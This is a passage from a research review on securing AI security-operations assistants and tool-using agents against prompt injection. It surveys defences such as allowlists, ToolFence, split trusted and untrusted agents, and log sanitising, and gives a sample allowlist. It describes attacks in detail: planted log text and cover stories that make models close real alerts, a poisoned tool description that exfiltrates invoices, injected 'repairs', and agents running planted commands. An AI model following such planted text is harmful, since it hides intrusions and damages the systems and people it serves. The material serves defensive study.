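A separate Splunk advisory, *Risky command safeguards bypass using the “/services/streams/search“ REST endpoint* (2025), disclosed a flaw that let a low-privileged user run a saved search containing a risky command with the permissions of a more privileged user. Splunk rated the flaw as low severity, but it is a reason to keep the assistant's saved queries under an account that has no more access than the assistant does.

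The time window for a search needs a minimum length as much as a maximum. A maximum controls cost and keeps old data out of reach, but text planted in a username could still make the assistant search only the hour before the break-in. The simplest way to enforce both limits is for the application to set the window itself, from thirty days before the alert until now. The application can also cap how often each tool runs. Splunk's server lets administrators limit how many times each tool runs in a one-minute window.

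Saved queries make the assistant less flexible. A new kind of attack may leave traces in a table that no saved query covers, and the assistant will then miss the attack or have to stop and ask. A sensible compromise is to give the assistant saved queries for familiar alerts and leave free-form searches to analysts. The team can use the gateway's log of refused requests to decide which queries to write next.

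Runbooks need a similar restriction, because the model treats them as instructions. Someone who changes the runbook for unfamiliar sign-ins to read "close the case if the device is unregistered" has redirected every such investigation, and no gateway will detect it. The assistant should not have permission to edit runbooks, and the lookup tool should return only versions that a named person has approved. Thakker raises a related problem in recovering from an attack. A hijacked agent that can write to its memory, a shared configuration file or a reply template can leave an instruction there for its next session. The team then has to revoke the agent's credentials and clean everything it could write to. For the six-tool assistant, that means checking its case notes.

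### Attacks that change only the arguments

Even a well-formed call to an approved tool can serve an attacker. Li and colleagues use the term "within-tool hijacking" for attacks that keep the tool the user wanted but change what it acts on. In their example, a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the company named in a bill, and planted text causes the agent to send the $100 elsewhere. The tool and the amount are correct, so an allowlist of tool names doesn't block the payment. In a SOC, a planted username might cause the model to search a different employee's history or, with the disable-user tool, lock out a different account. The planted username is also a valid account name, so a format check wouldn't catch the change.

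ToolFence, the defence that Li and colleagues built, checks where each value came from:

1. Before the agent reads any outside data, a separate language model reads the user's request and a reviewed list of tools. It drafts a set of permissions, each of which names a tool, the kind of effect it may have, the allowed source of each argument and the number of times it may run.
2. Each argument gets one of three rules. It must equal a value from the user's request or a trusted record, it must appear in the output of a specified earlier tool call, or it is free because it carries no authority.
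3. When the agent proposes a call, ordinary code compares it with the permissions, without using a language model.
4. If no permission covers the call, an isolated language model reviews it and may issue a new permission. The code then checks the call again.

The code keeps track of permissions with a Petri net, a formal model in which tokens move between places and a step can happen only when the right tokens are present. Tool output can supply data, but it can never create a permission token. A call runs only if four conditions hold:

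```
allow = right stage of the task
        AND right tool and effect
        AND every argument satisfies its rule
        AND uses remaining > 0
```

In the bill example, the code allows only one payment to one recipient, so it blocks both a payment to the attacker and a second payment to the correct company.

Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on four benchmarks, using four language models. AgentDojo, which simulates everyday work such as banking and messaging, supplied 524 attacks that call for a different tool and 85 that stay within the same one. The other benchmarks covered poisoned tool descriptions, poisoned memory and attacks that unfold over many steps. On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, ToolFence cut attack success from 21.2% to zero. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell only from 66.3% to 64.3%. The average task took 10.3 seconds instead of 6.3.

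For judging an allowlist, the more useful result comes from switching off parts of the system. Li and colleagues did this with the model Llama 3.3 70B, on a benchmark that mixes planted instructions with poisoned memory:

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45.4% | 40.1% |
| ToolFence without argument checks | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| ToolFence without new permissions during a task | 4.8% | 35.8% |
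| Full ToolFence | 5.1% | 44.3% |

The rules about tools, effects, stages and use limits stopped about half of the attacks that had worked, and the argument checks stopped most of the rest. In the third row, where the system couldn't issue new permissions, the agent completed fewer tasks than it did with no defence because the first draft of the permissions had left out steps that the work required.

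In a smaller test of 285 unauthorised calls, checking the tool stopped 31, checking the source of the arguments stopped another 23, and the stage and use limits stopped 113 each. These proportions are weak evidence about real attacks, because Li and colleagues added wrong-stage and repeated calls to the test set. The five calls that got through all came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's bank account as that of a new landlord. ToolFence could trace the value to the user but could not detect that someone had deceived him.

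Long attacks remain the largest gap. On the benchmark built for them, 29.4% succeeded against ToolFence with Qwen3-max and 38.3% with Llama 3.3 70B. Li and colleagues explain that an attacker can spread instructions over several records until a harmful step looks like a necessary part of the job, and the reviewing model may then issue too broad a permission. The AgentDojo attacks used six fixed styles of wording, so the zero result there doesn't show how ToolFence would do against an attacker who had studied it. None of the four benchmarks simulates a SOC.

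ToolFence takes its authority from a user's request, but a SOC investigation often starts from an alert, and parts of that alert come from the attacker. The gateway can trust the account identifier that the company's directory recorded for a successful sign-in, but not the username that someone typed during a failed one. The attacker can influence even the trustworthy identifier by choosing whose account to break into.

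### Keeping raw logs away from powerful tools

ToolFence lets one model read everything and then checks its calls. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) instead splits the agent in two to keep the attacker's text away from the model that makes the calls. A trusted agent plans the work and holds the powerful credential, while an untrusted agent reads outside data and has a credential that gives access to little or nothing sensitive.

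In this design, the SIEM would return the rows from the sign-in search, including the planted username. The system would store them and show the trusted agent only a label, such as #DATA0. The trusted agent would then send the untrusted agent a request to find the device used in #DATA0. The untrusted agent would read the rows and return an answer, which the system would replace with another label, #DATA1. The trusted agent could put #DATA1 in a case note without reading the answer, because the system fills in the text when the tool runs.

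The system also uses the labels to decide when to involve a person. It asks the user before the trusted agent uses labelled data in a call that the untrusted agent couldn't make. It also asks before the trusted agent reads outside text and acts on it. This covers attacks that contain no planted command, such as an installation guide that lists a malicious download as one of its steps.

Kim and colleagues tested Prompt Flow Integrity with four commercial models from 2024, on AgentDojo and on a set of shell tasks. They extended both benchmarks with attacks that planted false data as well as instructions. When the models had no defence, attacks succeeded in 39% to 81% of AgentDojo tasks. With Prompt Flow Integrity, no attacks succeeded against any model on either benchmark.

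That zero depends on counting an attack as stopped whenever the system warned the user, since the user might decide not to proceed. A user who approves everything would get a different result. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the system asked about 1.5 questions per task, compared with about 4.1 for a system that asks before every tool call. Even so, a SOC that handles 500 alerts a day would face about 750 questions a day if each alert were a similar task.

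The design also lowered the GPT-4o agent's completion rate on the AgentDojo tasks from 81% to 62%. Most of the failures that Kim and colleagues examined happened because the trusted agent misused the labels or asked the untrusted agent a badly formed question. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes. The protected agent also took 63% longer on the AgentDojo tasks and more than three times as long on the shell tasks.

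The split suits response actions well, because the model that can disable an account never reads a username containing an instruction to do so. It suits the verdict, which is the main product, less well. Whether a sign-in is safe depends on what the logs contain, so almost every useful answer would include untrusted data and trigger a question. To reduce the risk, a SOC could have the log reader return only fixed fields, such as "device registered: yes or no" and a count of failed sign-ins. These fields cannot hold a sentence of instructions, but text in the logs can still mislead the log reader into filling them in wrongly.

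### When an approved tool changes

All these checks assume that a tool has not changed since the team approved it. In June 2026, Microsoft's incident-response team described how an attacker can exploit this assumption through a tool's description, which the model reads to decide when and how to call the tool. In their scenario, a finance team connects its assistant to an outside server that checks suppliers' bank details. The owner of the service approves the server, but nobody does a separate security review.

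A later update changes the tool's description but not its name or visible summary. The new description includes an instruction to fetch the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary to each request, supposedly to help detect fraud. Some configurations accept a changed description without requiring new approval. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the assistant collects the invoices and sends them to the server, which returns a believable answer and passes the invoices to the attacker. Microsoft names no affected organisation, but it reports that attackers used techniques of this kind in 2026.

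Each call in the scenario went to an approved tool, so a gateway that checks only tool names would have flagged nothing. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* argues more generally that a control at one layer of an agent can't detect an attack at another. A gateway that checked calls against a saved copy of the approved arguments might have detected this attack, because the invoice summary was sent in an extra argument. That check would not have helped if the attacker had used an existing free-text argument.

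Microsoft recommends keeping a company-wide list of approved publishers and servers. It also advises teams to turn off the "Allow all" setting on MCP connections, enable only the tools an agent needs, and review changes to a tool's description as strictly as changes to the system prompt. A gateway can enforce that review by storing a fingerprint of each approved description and refusing the tool when the fingerprint no longer matches. ToolFence drafts its permissions from a reviewed copy of the tool list, which a hostile description can't alter. On a benchmark of poisoned descriptions, it cut the attack success rate with Qwen3-max from 38.1% to 6.1%.

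The team should also pin the version of any server it runs itself, so that an update takes effect only after review. If an outside company runs the server, the team can detect a new description but not a change in the code behind it. Pinning can also delay security fixes. A SOC that had pinned Splunk's MCP server just before version 0.2.4 would have kept the sub-search flaw until someone approved the fix, so security updates need a faster review than new features. Thakker suggests running automated attack tests whenever someone adds a tool or connector, and the same tests can speed up this review.

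### A sample allowlist

The following list covers the six-tool version of the example assistant. Names, versions and numbers are illustrative. "From alert" means the application copies the value from a field that the company's own systems filled in, so the model can't change it. The case note's text is the only argument the model writes freely, so the system labels every note as unverified. A SOC that wants response actions could add them later as fixed commands that need an analyst's approval.

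```
DEFAULT: refuse the call and log it
IF this list or the log is unavailable: refuse every call
EDITORS: two named engineers; each reviews the other's changes
         the assistant has no write access to this list

SERVERS
  siem-server    version 2.0.3
  case-server    version 1.4.1
  Refuse any tool whose description or arguments differ
  from the reviewed copy.

CREDENTIALS
  Separate for each server; expire after 15 minutes.
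  siem-server: read-only access to sign_in_log and firewall_log
  case-server: read access to the records below;
               may add notes to the open case, nothing else

TOOLS
  siem_search
    query      one of: sign_ins_for_account, activity_from_address
    account    from alert
    address    from alert
    period     30 days before the alert until now
    results    at most 1,000 rows, plus the total count
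    limits     60 seconds per search; 20 searches per case

  alert_details
    alert      from alert

  runbook_lookup
    runbook    the approved version for this type of alert
    editors    SOC leads only

  threat_lookup
    address    from alert
    source     local copy of the database; no outside connection

  asset_owner_lookup
    machine    from alert

  add_case_note
    case       the open case
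    text       free, up to 2,000 characters
    label      "written by assistant, unverified"
    visible to SOC staff only
    limits     5 notes per case

NOT LISTED, SO REFUSED
  isolate_host, disable_user, shell, cloud_admin,
  production_database, email, and any tool added later
```

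## Experiments with attacker-written logs

An attacker who plants text in a log can make the assistant call an attack harmless or leave it out of a summary. The attacker can also make the assistant change something on their behalf. Researchers have measured how often each happens.

### A model that could only give its opinion

Pandey and Bhujang gave logs containing planted text to GPT-4o mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. The model had to label each log, summarise it and recommend a response. It could not search the SIEM or change anything. The imagined attacker knew only that some language model would read the logs.

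For each test, Pandey and Bhujang generated 200 synthetic logs, 120 of which recorded attacks such as password guessing or SQL injection (slipping database commands into a web request). They then added planted text to one attacker-controlled field in each of those 120. The text came in four kinds:

- A direct override tells the model to disregard its instructions.
- False authority claims that someone senior in the SOC has already approved the entry.
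- Forged structure imitates the format around the log, for instance by pretending that the log has ended and a verdict follows.
- Disguised text looks like encoded or machine-generated data.

The experiments tested each kind of attacker-written log with no defence and with three simple ones. Structured prompting puts each field in tags and tells the model that the contents are untrusted data. Sanitising adds a filter to the structured prompt that blanks out suspicious phrases before the model reads them. Constrained output uses the structured prompt without the filter and limits the answer to a few fixed forms. Across three tasks, this made 48 tests.

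Direct overrides never got a malicious log labelled benign and succeeded at most 15% of the time on the other tasks. Disguised text failed in every test. The table gives the success rates for the other two kinds of attack, false authority and forged structure, and the average over all four kinds and all three tasks.

| Defence | False authority: label | False authority: summary | False authority: advice | Forged structure: label | Forged structure: summary | Forged structure: advice | Average, all kinds |
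|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 49% | 34% | 17% | 96% | 39% | 26.6% |
| Structured prompting | 15% | 44% | 11% | 17% | 75% | 37% | 17.3% |
| Sanitising | 22% | 35% | 21% | 22% | 27% | 8% | 13.2% |
| Constrained output | 33% | 24% | 20% | 16% | 38% | 10% | 11.8% |

An attack on a label succeeded if the model called the malicious log benign, and an attack on the advice succeeded if the model recommended doing nothing or discouraged escalation. An attack on a summary succeeded if the model accepted the planted claim, left out the malicious activity, or concluded that the activity was harmless when the log contradicted this. According to the paper, the 96% consisted almost entirely of omissions and softened descriptions, so a monitor looking for the word "benign" would have missed them. However, the paper's sample of a corrupted summary does call the log benign, so this breakdown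 is less certain than the total.

The averages make the defences look better than they are because they include two kinds of text that rarely worked, which an attacker has no reason to use. An attacker who picks the best kind for each task succeeds 33% of the time on labels, 38% on summaries and 20% on advice under constrained output. Under sanitising, the rates are 22%, 35% and 21%. By that measure, sanitising does at least as well as constrained output, which has the lowest average success rate.

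Pandey and Bhujang don't report a run without planted text, so some of these failures could be ordinary mistakes. This probably matters little for labels, because the model never called a malicious log benign when the planted text was an override or a disguised instruction. Those cases are an imperfect control, since such text may itself make a log look more suspicious. There is even less evidence on whether planted text caused the failures in summaries.

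The study was also limited to one small model, synthetic logs, and an attacker who could not see an answer and try again. Real logs get cut off and reformatted on their way into a SIEM, which could help or hurt an attack.

An allowlist could not have prevented any of these failures, because the model had no tools to remove. In the undefended test, it still cleared about 82 of 120 malicious logs when someone claimed to have approved them.

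### Why restricting the answer helped unevenly

In the labelling task, constrained output did much worse than structured prompting alone against false authority, even though it is structured prompting with an extra restriction. About 40 of the 120 malicious logs passed as benign, compared with 18 under structured prompting. The paper gives margins of error of roughly 7 to 9 percentage points, so the difference is probably not chance.

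The restriction applies only after the model has read the log, when it may already have accepted the claim that a senior colleague approved the entry. The restriction also still allows the model to answer "benign". This explains why the restriction didn't help, but not why it made things worse.

Pandey and Bhujang suggest that when the model has only two possible answers, the claim of authority makes it more likely to label doubtful cases "benign". They didn't test this, and their description of the method lists three labels, including "suspicious". The model seems to have rarely used that label, so the choice may have been close to binary in practice. Requiring a fixed answer format may also have turned some hedged answers into "benign" labels, but nobody has tested that either.

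The restriction helped more with summaries, where a model can do harm just by choosing softer words. Attacks that forged structure succeeded 75% of the time under structured prompting and 38% when the model had to use a template, though it could still pick the harmless-sounding template. The filter that removed text beforehand did better, reducing attack success to 27%. The obvious next step is to combine input filtering with restricted answers, which the study did not try.

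### Newer models and attackers who try again

Few studies test attacker-written logs on 2026 models. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) comes closest. It simulated a company of 200 people with 35 log sources, modelled on Google's published infrastructure. Two Google models, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and the stronger Gemini 4, read alerts and decided which to close without showing them to an analyst.

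Planted instructions had little effect. In a comparison of the same cases with and without them, flash-lite closed one attack case because of the planted text and Gemini 4 closed none. This agrees with Pandey and Bhujang's result for direct overrides. Their simulated analyst, based on older research on prompt injection, predicted a 92% success rate for undefended overrides in labelling, but the rate with the real model was 0%. Results from a few years ago evidently don't reliably predict which wording works now.

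Canale then had another language model play the attacker. The attacker wrote text for fields an intruder controls, such as a program's command line, saw the verdict and tried again. Excluding cases that the models closed without any planted text, flash-lite closed 22% after one attempt and 56% within eight. Gemini 4 closed 17% after one attempt, and the figure was the same after four. These percentages are rough because they are based on 27 cases for flash-lite and 24 for Gemini 4. The attacker also had the advantage of seeing each verdict, while a real intruder would have to guess it from whether he keeps his access.

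The texts that worked were cover stories. In one, an engineering team had supposedly authorised a debugging tool for an urgent repair. The username planted in the 3 a.m. sign-in, which identifies the address as belonging to an approved VPN, is a similar cover story. Telling a model to treat log fields as data doesn't help much here, because a cover story is false data rather than an instruction.

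Other models are also vulnerable, although the evidence is thinner. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* reports that a planted log entry misled a SOC summariser in 362 of 2,250 runs (16.1%) across five open models. The percentages from different studies cannot be ranked against each other because the studies used different logs, attacks and definitions of success.

Canale's models also missed many attacks when the logs contained no planted text. When they judged every alert, they removed about 90% of the false positives, but they left 12 to 17 of the 39 detected attack cases with no alert. Gemini 4 left 12. This may be a bigger problem for a SOC than planted text, since it can hide intruders who don't use prompt injection.

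His remedy was to limit which alerts the model may close. A fixed rule sends high-risk alerts straight to analysts and lets the model close the others only if it reports a confidence of at least 90%. In three simulations of the full system, the rule alone sent 102 of 127 detected attack cases to analysts. Gemini 4 decided the other 25 and passed all of them on. In three new simulations, it failed to pass on four. The adaptive attacker targeted seven cases in the full system and hid none of them from analysts. In two of the seven, the model closed the targeted alert, but the case still reached analysts because the attack had also raised an alert that the attacker couldn't influence.

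Capability minimisation helps with verdicts because a team can withhold or restrict the assistant's ability to close alerts. An assistant with only the six tools in the sample allowlist can write "safe" in a case note, but the alert stays open until a person closes it.

### Logs that suggest a harmful repair

Some companies use AI agents to find and fix faults in running services, a practice called AIOps ("AI for IT operations"). Much like a SOC assistant, such an agent responds to an alert, reads logs and other measurements, and proposes or carries out a remedy. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) tested whether an outsider could choose the remedy. The study first appeared online in August 2025, so the models it tested are now more than a year old.

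Their attack is automatic and needs no inside knowledge:

1. A program explores the public website and lists every place that accepts input.
2. It sends faulty requests with planted text in their fields. Services tend to log failed requests along with whatever caused the failure, so some of the text ends up in the logs.
3. The flood of errors raises an alert, which starts the agent. In the main tests this took more than 100 errors in a minute.
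4. The agent reads the logs, finds what looks like an explanation and proposes the attacker's remedy.

On one test application, 120 requests left planted text in 29 log entries. The text gives a false but plausible cause for the errors and a repair to match. The agent can follow it without abandoning its task, because the repair seems to complete that task. Pasquini and colleagues call this "adversarial reward-hacking", after the tendency of AI systems to take shortcuts that satisfy a goal without serving its purpose.

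The experiments covered three applications (a social network, a shop and a hotel booking site), two agent designs and two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The attacker wanted the agent to make one of three repairs: adding a malicious source of software, downgrading a program to a version with known flaws, or weakening a security setting. Each of the 36 combinations ran five times, for a total of 180 trials.

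The attack succeeded 90% of the time overall, and 82.2% of the time against the most resistant pairing of agent and model. The application affected the success rate more than the model did. Rates ranged from 97% on the social network to 82% on the hotel site, where planted text could only enter through web addresses and often arrived garbled. In a smaller test, the attack succeeded in 11 of 15 runs against agents that inspected the system on a schedule, without an alert.

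Pasquini and colleagues placed ten ordinary injection phrases before the same remedies, in the setup that had been easiest to attack. Here too, none succeeded, and the agent recognised the text as malicious in just over half of the runs.

The study counted an attack as successful when the agent's proposed remedy matched the attacker's. Another language model judged whether they matched, and the researchers found no errors in the 20 runs they checked by hand. The agents had shell access, but the 90% figure measures only what they proposed, not whether they damaged any systems. A proposal alone can still be dangerous, because the remedies resemble ordinary maintenance and an engineer might approve them. The agents sometimes made the remedies more convincing by adding true details that the attacker hadn't supplied, such as the exact version of the server software.

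Prompt-injection detectors were little help. Detectors from Microsoft and Meta flagged none of the planted text, and a research detector called DataSentinel flagged 15%. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) reports similar results for planted cloud logs. Microsoft's detector flagged one of 32 and Google's flagged none, although both flagged the same text once Shah removed the log formatting around it.

Pasquini and colleagues' own defence, AIOpsShield, replaces the contents of log fields that contain text from inputs with neutral labels, such as "User#12", without checking whether they contain an attack. Before the agent goes live, AIOpsShield sends a harmless marker through every input it can find, checks where the marker appears in the logs, and builds templates that identify those fields. It makes the replacements when the agent later reads a log. The same value always gets the same label, and people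 can still read the original log.

With the shield in place, none of the attacks worked. The agent solved 17 of 36 ordinary repair tasks, compared with 18 without it. However, the researchers reran only their existing attacks, not new ones designed to beat the shield. The shield also fails if the setup misses a field or the attacker can reach the agent another way, such as through a malicious tool.

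The researchers expect their attack to work on AI-driven SOCs as well, but leave testing this to future work. Their defence would probably transfer less well, because recognising an attack often depends on what a user typed, while repairing a fault rarely does. In the sign-in example, the assistant could see "User#12" instead of the planted username and still count the failed attempts from that address. But in an SQL injection alert, the attacker's text is the evidence, and if the shield hides it, the model can't distinguish an attack from a mistyped search.

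### Wrong verdicts and wrong actions

A corrupted action can do immediate damage that goes far beyond hiding an intruder. Shah gave eight models tools for running commands, asked them to investigate and fix problems, and planted commands in their logs. The test software intercepted every command, so none ran. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B tried to run the planted command word for word in 86.2% of trials, GPT-4o in 52.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did.

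Sonnet never issued the planted command, but it issued some other command that Shah's rules classed as dangerous in 19.4% of the trials with planted text, and in none of the 50 trials with harmless logs. The planted text apparently changed its behaviour even though it refused the planted command. The same conclusion can't be drawn for Opus, which issued dangerous commands slightly more often on the harmless logs (18%) than on those with planted text (15.6%).

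Telling the models only to report, and not to fix anything, cut the rate at which seven of the eight ran the planted command to below 2%. Llama still ran it in 30% of trials. Shah points out that removing the command tools would have cut Llama's rate to zero.

In *NetInjectBench*, Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of blocking one dangerous tool. They planted text in the tickets, logs and chat messages that network-operations agents read. Three small open models chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of 240 attack runs. Blocking the tool that changes network settings cut this to 5%, and the remaining cases must have involved other tools. It also blocked every legitimate change, which is a drawback for a network team but less of one for a SOC that never wanted its assistant to change settings.

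Nothing comparable can block a verdict, which also limits how well an allowlist protects against Pasquini and colleagues' attack. Without a shell, the agent can't downgrade the software, but it can still recommend the downgrade to an engineer who has one. This is a large improvement if the engineer checks the agent's advice, but only a small one if she has stopped checking.

An attacker can benefit from a wrong verdict even if it falls short of "benign". *ALIBI* (2026), a study of false claims of legitimacy inside malware, points out that analysts often work through samples in order of severity. Downgrading a sample from "malicious" to "suspicious" therefore moves it down the queue. Seymour, in *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster at the DEF CON security conference, adds that an attacker may settle for stopping the assistant from reaching any verdict.

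If a misled assistant disables the payroll manager's account, she will call within the hour, and the log will show what happened. An intrusion that the assistant marks as safe is harder to notice, because nobody calls and the alert looks like the many false positives it closed correctly. A SOC that lets an assistant close alerts therefore has to look for its mistakes, for example by having analysts recheck a random sample of closed alerts against the raw logs before seeing the assistant's summary.

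## Experiments that restrict an agent's tools

Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues blocked the tool that changes network settings, which stopped most of the attacks but also all of the legitimate changes. Any test of tool restriction has to measure both effects. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed way of doing this, and recommends measuring wrongly refused calls, the burden on users and delay as well as attacks prevented. Most of the experiments in this section report only attack success and tasks completed, and most simulate office work rather than security work.

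### Choosing tools before reading the data

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is an early benchmark with 97 tasks, such as paying a bill or summarising a day's appointments, and 629 attack cases that each pair a task with a planted instruction. Li, Cao and Xiao later used it for ToolFence.

One of the defences tested was a tool filter. Before the model sees any outside data, it reads the user's request and the list of tools, selects the tools the task is likely to require, and loses access to the rest. For example, an agent that only has to summarise emails keeps the tool for reading them but not the one for sending them.

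Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 7.5% of the time with the filter, while the benchmark's standard attack succeeded 47.7% of the time without any defence. The filter also does not seem to have reduced performance on ordinary work. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) rescored the published runs on 76 of the tasks and found that the agent completed 69.7% of them with the filter and 67.1% without it. A classifier that looked for planted text stopped about as many attacks but reduced completion to 42.1%.

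The filter works well on AgentDojo because many tasks only read data, while the attacks need to send or change something. It can't help when the attack needs only tools the task also needs, as when planted text redirects a bill payment. Debenedetti and colleagues found this overlap in 17% of their attack cases. If attacks succeeded at their usual rate of 48% in those cases and never in the others, the overall rate would be about 8%, close to the 7.5% they measured. This is a rough check, because success rates varied a lot between tasks, but it suggests that a perfect choice of tools would not have lowered the rate much further.

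In a SOC, an attack that aims to change the assistant's verdict needs only the log search and the case note. The assistant needs both tools for its own task, so removing the other tools does not block the attack. Debenedetti and colleagues describe the same problem with a hotel listing that contains an instruction to recommend that hotel.

They also warn about agents that handle several tasks without clearing their context, because planted text could tell the model to wait for a later task that provides the tool the attack needs. A fixed allowlist prevents this attack, since later alerts don't add tools, but an assistant that works through a queue in one long session could still carry a planted instruction from one case into the next.

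### What a strict list blocks

Tests of the tool filter don't show how much protection comes from the list itself and how much from further rules. Shavit, who works for the security company Silverfort, separated the two. A language model, GPT-5.2, read each user's request and the tool catalogue, then wrote a short plan naming an average of about four of the 11 to 28 tools. Ordinary code then checked recorded runs of a 2024 version of GPT-4o against the plan. The table shows the results as he added rules. A task is "flagged" if the code would refuse at least one call or send it for review.

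| Rules | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks blocked | Ordinary tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – | – |
| Tool allowlist | 10.2% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Allowlist and argument rules | 5.5% | 16.2% | 32.9% |
| All checks, including the order of steps | 3.3% | 31.1% | 40.4% |

The list of names provided most of the protection. Rules about order were not worth adding, because they stopped few more attacks and nearly doubled the number of blocked tasks.

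Another change let through every tool that only reads the user's own data. Under the plain allowlist, this cut the blocked tasks from 16.2% to 8.8%. Attack success didn't change when Shavit measured it at the first call that could do harm, because those calls were still checked. He kept the restriction on one reading tool, which fetches web pages. When he exempted it too, attack success under the full set of rules rose from 2.0% to 5.8%, because an agent can leak private data through a web address, as with the threat-intelligence lookup.

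These figures come from replaying old logs, in which the agent can't react to a refused tool call. The replay overstates the protection because a live agent could look for another route, and it overstates the number of lost tasks because a live agent could adapt and finish with other tools. The second error may be large, given that the live tool filter lost no tasks overall.

Newer models may ignore a familiar attack but still follow a less familiar one. In a small live trial, GPT-5.2 without any defence followed none of 20 planted instructions, but these used AgentDojo's standard wording from 2024, which newer models have probably seen in training. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested more carefully crafted attacks on four models, with 500 attack cases per model in each of two agent designs. On average, attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time against agents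 that decided one step at a time and 79.05% of the time against agents that planned first. In the first design, attacks on both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash succeeded more than 90% of the time.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) avoids this uncertainty by simulating a model that the attacker already controls. After the agent's first legitimate call, the test software inserts the attacker's call, whether or not the model would have made it. Two systems that check tool calls, one of them Progent, stopped every attack in this test. Under attack, the agent still completed about 59% of the banking tasks and 87% to 89% of the workspace tasks. This is a fairer test of an allowlist than counting how often a particular model follows a particular malicious instruction, because an allowlist is supposed to block the attacker's calls even when the model makes them.

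### When nobody can plan the task in advance

All of these results depend on knowing at the start which tools a task will need. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan partway through. They wrote 60 new tasks that all require this. The new tasks take about seven steps on average instead of three or four, and the agent has 33 tools available instead of 20. The tasks also include helpful instructions from outsiders, such as a shop's request to log in before paying, so an agent can't succeed by ignoring all outside instructions.

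The tool filter did badly:

| Model | Tasks completed, no filter | Tasks completed, filter | Attacks that succeeded, no filter | Attacks that succeeded, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 8.3% | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 1.7% | 20.6% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0% | 1.7% | 11.9% | 0% |

1.7% of 60 tasks is one task. The low attack rates in the last column are therefore unimpressive, because an agent that can do almost nothing can't do much for an attacker either. The filter had removed tools that looked irrelevant to the request but became necessary later. For example, an agent asked to buy something may see no use for an email tool until the shop emails it a login code.

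Letting the list change during the task had limited benefit. Progent, which had stopped every attack in the compromised-model test, updates its permissions as the agent works. With Progent, GPT-4o completed only 6.7% of the tasks on AgentDyn, and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 25%. Li, Wen and colleagues found that Progent had difficulty assigning permissions correctly when there were many tools, and that its mistakes accumulated until it had blocked almost everything useful. DRIFT, which starts with a plan and uses a second check to approve departures from it, had the best result among these systems. With DRIFT, attacks succeeded 0.8% of the time and GPT-4o completed 30% of the tasks, which was still over 40% fewer than it completed undefended.

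This is close to a worst case for planning ahead, because the researchers designed every task to require a change of plan. They also told the agents never to ask the user for confirmation, but a SOC assistant that gets stuck can ask an analyst.

Most unexpected turns in an investigation lead to another search rather than to a new kind of tool. For example, an analyst might search for an unfamiliar address, find a second account and search for that. People also write one allowlist for all of a SOC's alerts, rather than having a model guess the tools for each alert. A short allowlist that includes a flexible log search should therefore lose far less work than the filter did on AgentDyn. An allowlist of only saved queries is closer to the AgentDyn case, because someone has to foresee each search.

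### Showing a risky tool only after authorisation

Iyer and Babu propose a middle course between a fixed list and a guess at the start. Their method, risk-aware causal gating, recalculates the visible tools before every step. It needs a written contract for each tool, stating which facts the tool requires, which facts it produces, what it costs, how risky it is and which authorisation it needs. The software then does the following:

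1. It compares the facts established so far with the goal. If the goal is met, it shows no tools.
2. It searches for the cheapest chain of tools from the current facts to the goal, with an extra charge for risk.
3. It takes only the tools on that chain that could run next.
4. It hides any medium-risk or high-risk tool among them that lacks its authorisation.
5. If this leaves nothing, it shows the least risky tool that can obtain the missing authorisation, such as a request for the user's confirmation. If no trusted tool can obtain it, the software offers no risky action and asks for outside help.
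6. After the call, it adds the new facts and starts again.

In the experiments, every tool cost one unit, so the price of a chain was:

```
score = number of steps + λ × total risk
        (low = 0, medium = 1, high = 4)
```

The risk penalty, λ, determines how many extra steps the software will take to avoid a dangerous tool. Suppose the goal is to lock the account in the 3 a.m. sign-in, and there are two routes. The short route uses cloud administration, which requires an approved change request that no tool can produce. On the long route, the software fetches the alert details, asks the analyst to confirm and then disables the user.

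| Route | Steps | Risk | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud administration | 1 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Alert details, confirmation, disable user | 3 | 1 | 3.5 | 5 |

At λ = 2, the software picks the long route and reveals the disable-user tool only after the analyst agrees. At λ = 0.5, it picks cloud administration, then hides it because there is no change request, and stops, leaving the account open although a safe route existed. In this example, the choice changes at λ = 2/3.

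Iyer and Babu saw the same failure in their own tests. The method blocked half of the tasks that required authorisation when the penalty λ was 0.5, and none when it was 2. The lower penalty made the assistant less useful without making it less safe.

The benchmark has 100 simulated tools for email, calendars and files, and 182 tasks. In 80 of these tasks, a risky tool looks attractive before anyone has authorised it. Three differently worded attacks on each of the 80 gave 240 trials. The first agent tested was a script that always obeyed a planted instruction if the tool it named was visible.

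| Tools shown | Medium- and high-risk tools visible per step | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 26.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Ten best keyword matches | 2.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Every tool that could run now | 1.5 | 75% | 100% |
| Causal filtering (next step only, ignoring risk) | 0.2 | 25% | 100% |
| Gating, λ = 0.5 | 0.15 | 0% | 89% |
| Gating, λ = 2 | 0.18 | 0% | 100% |

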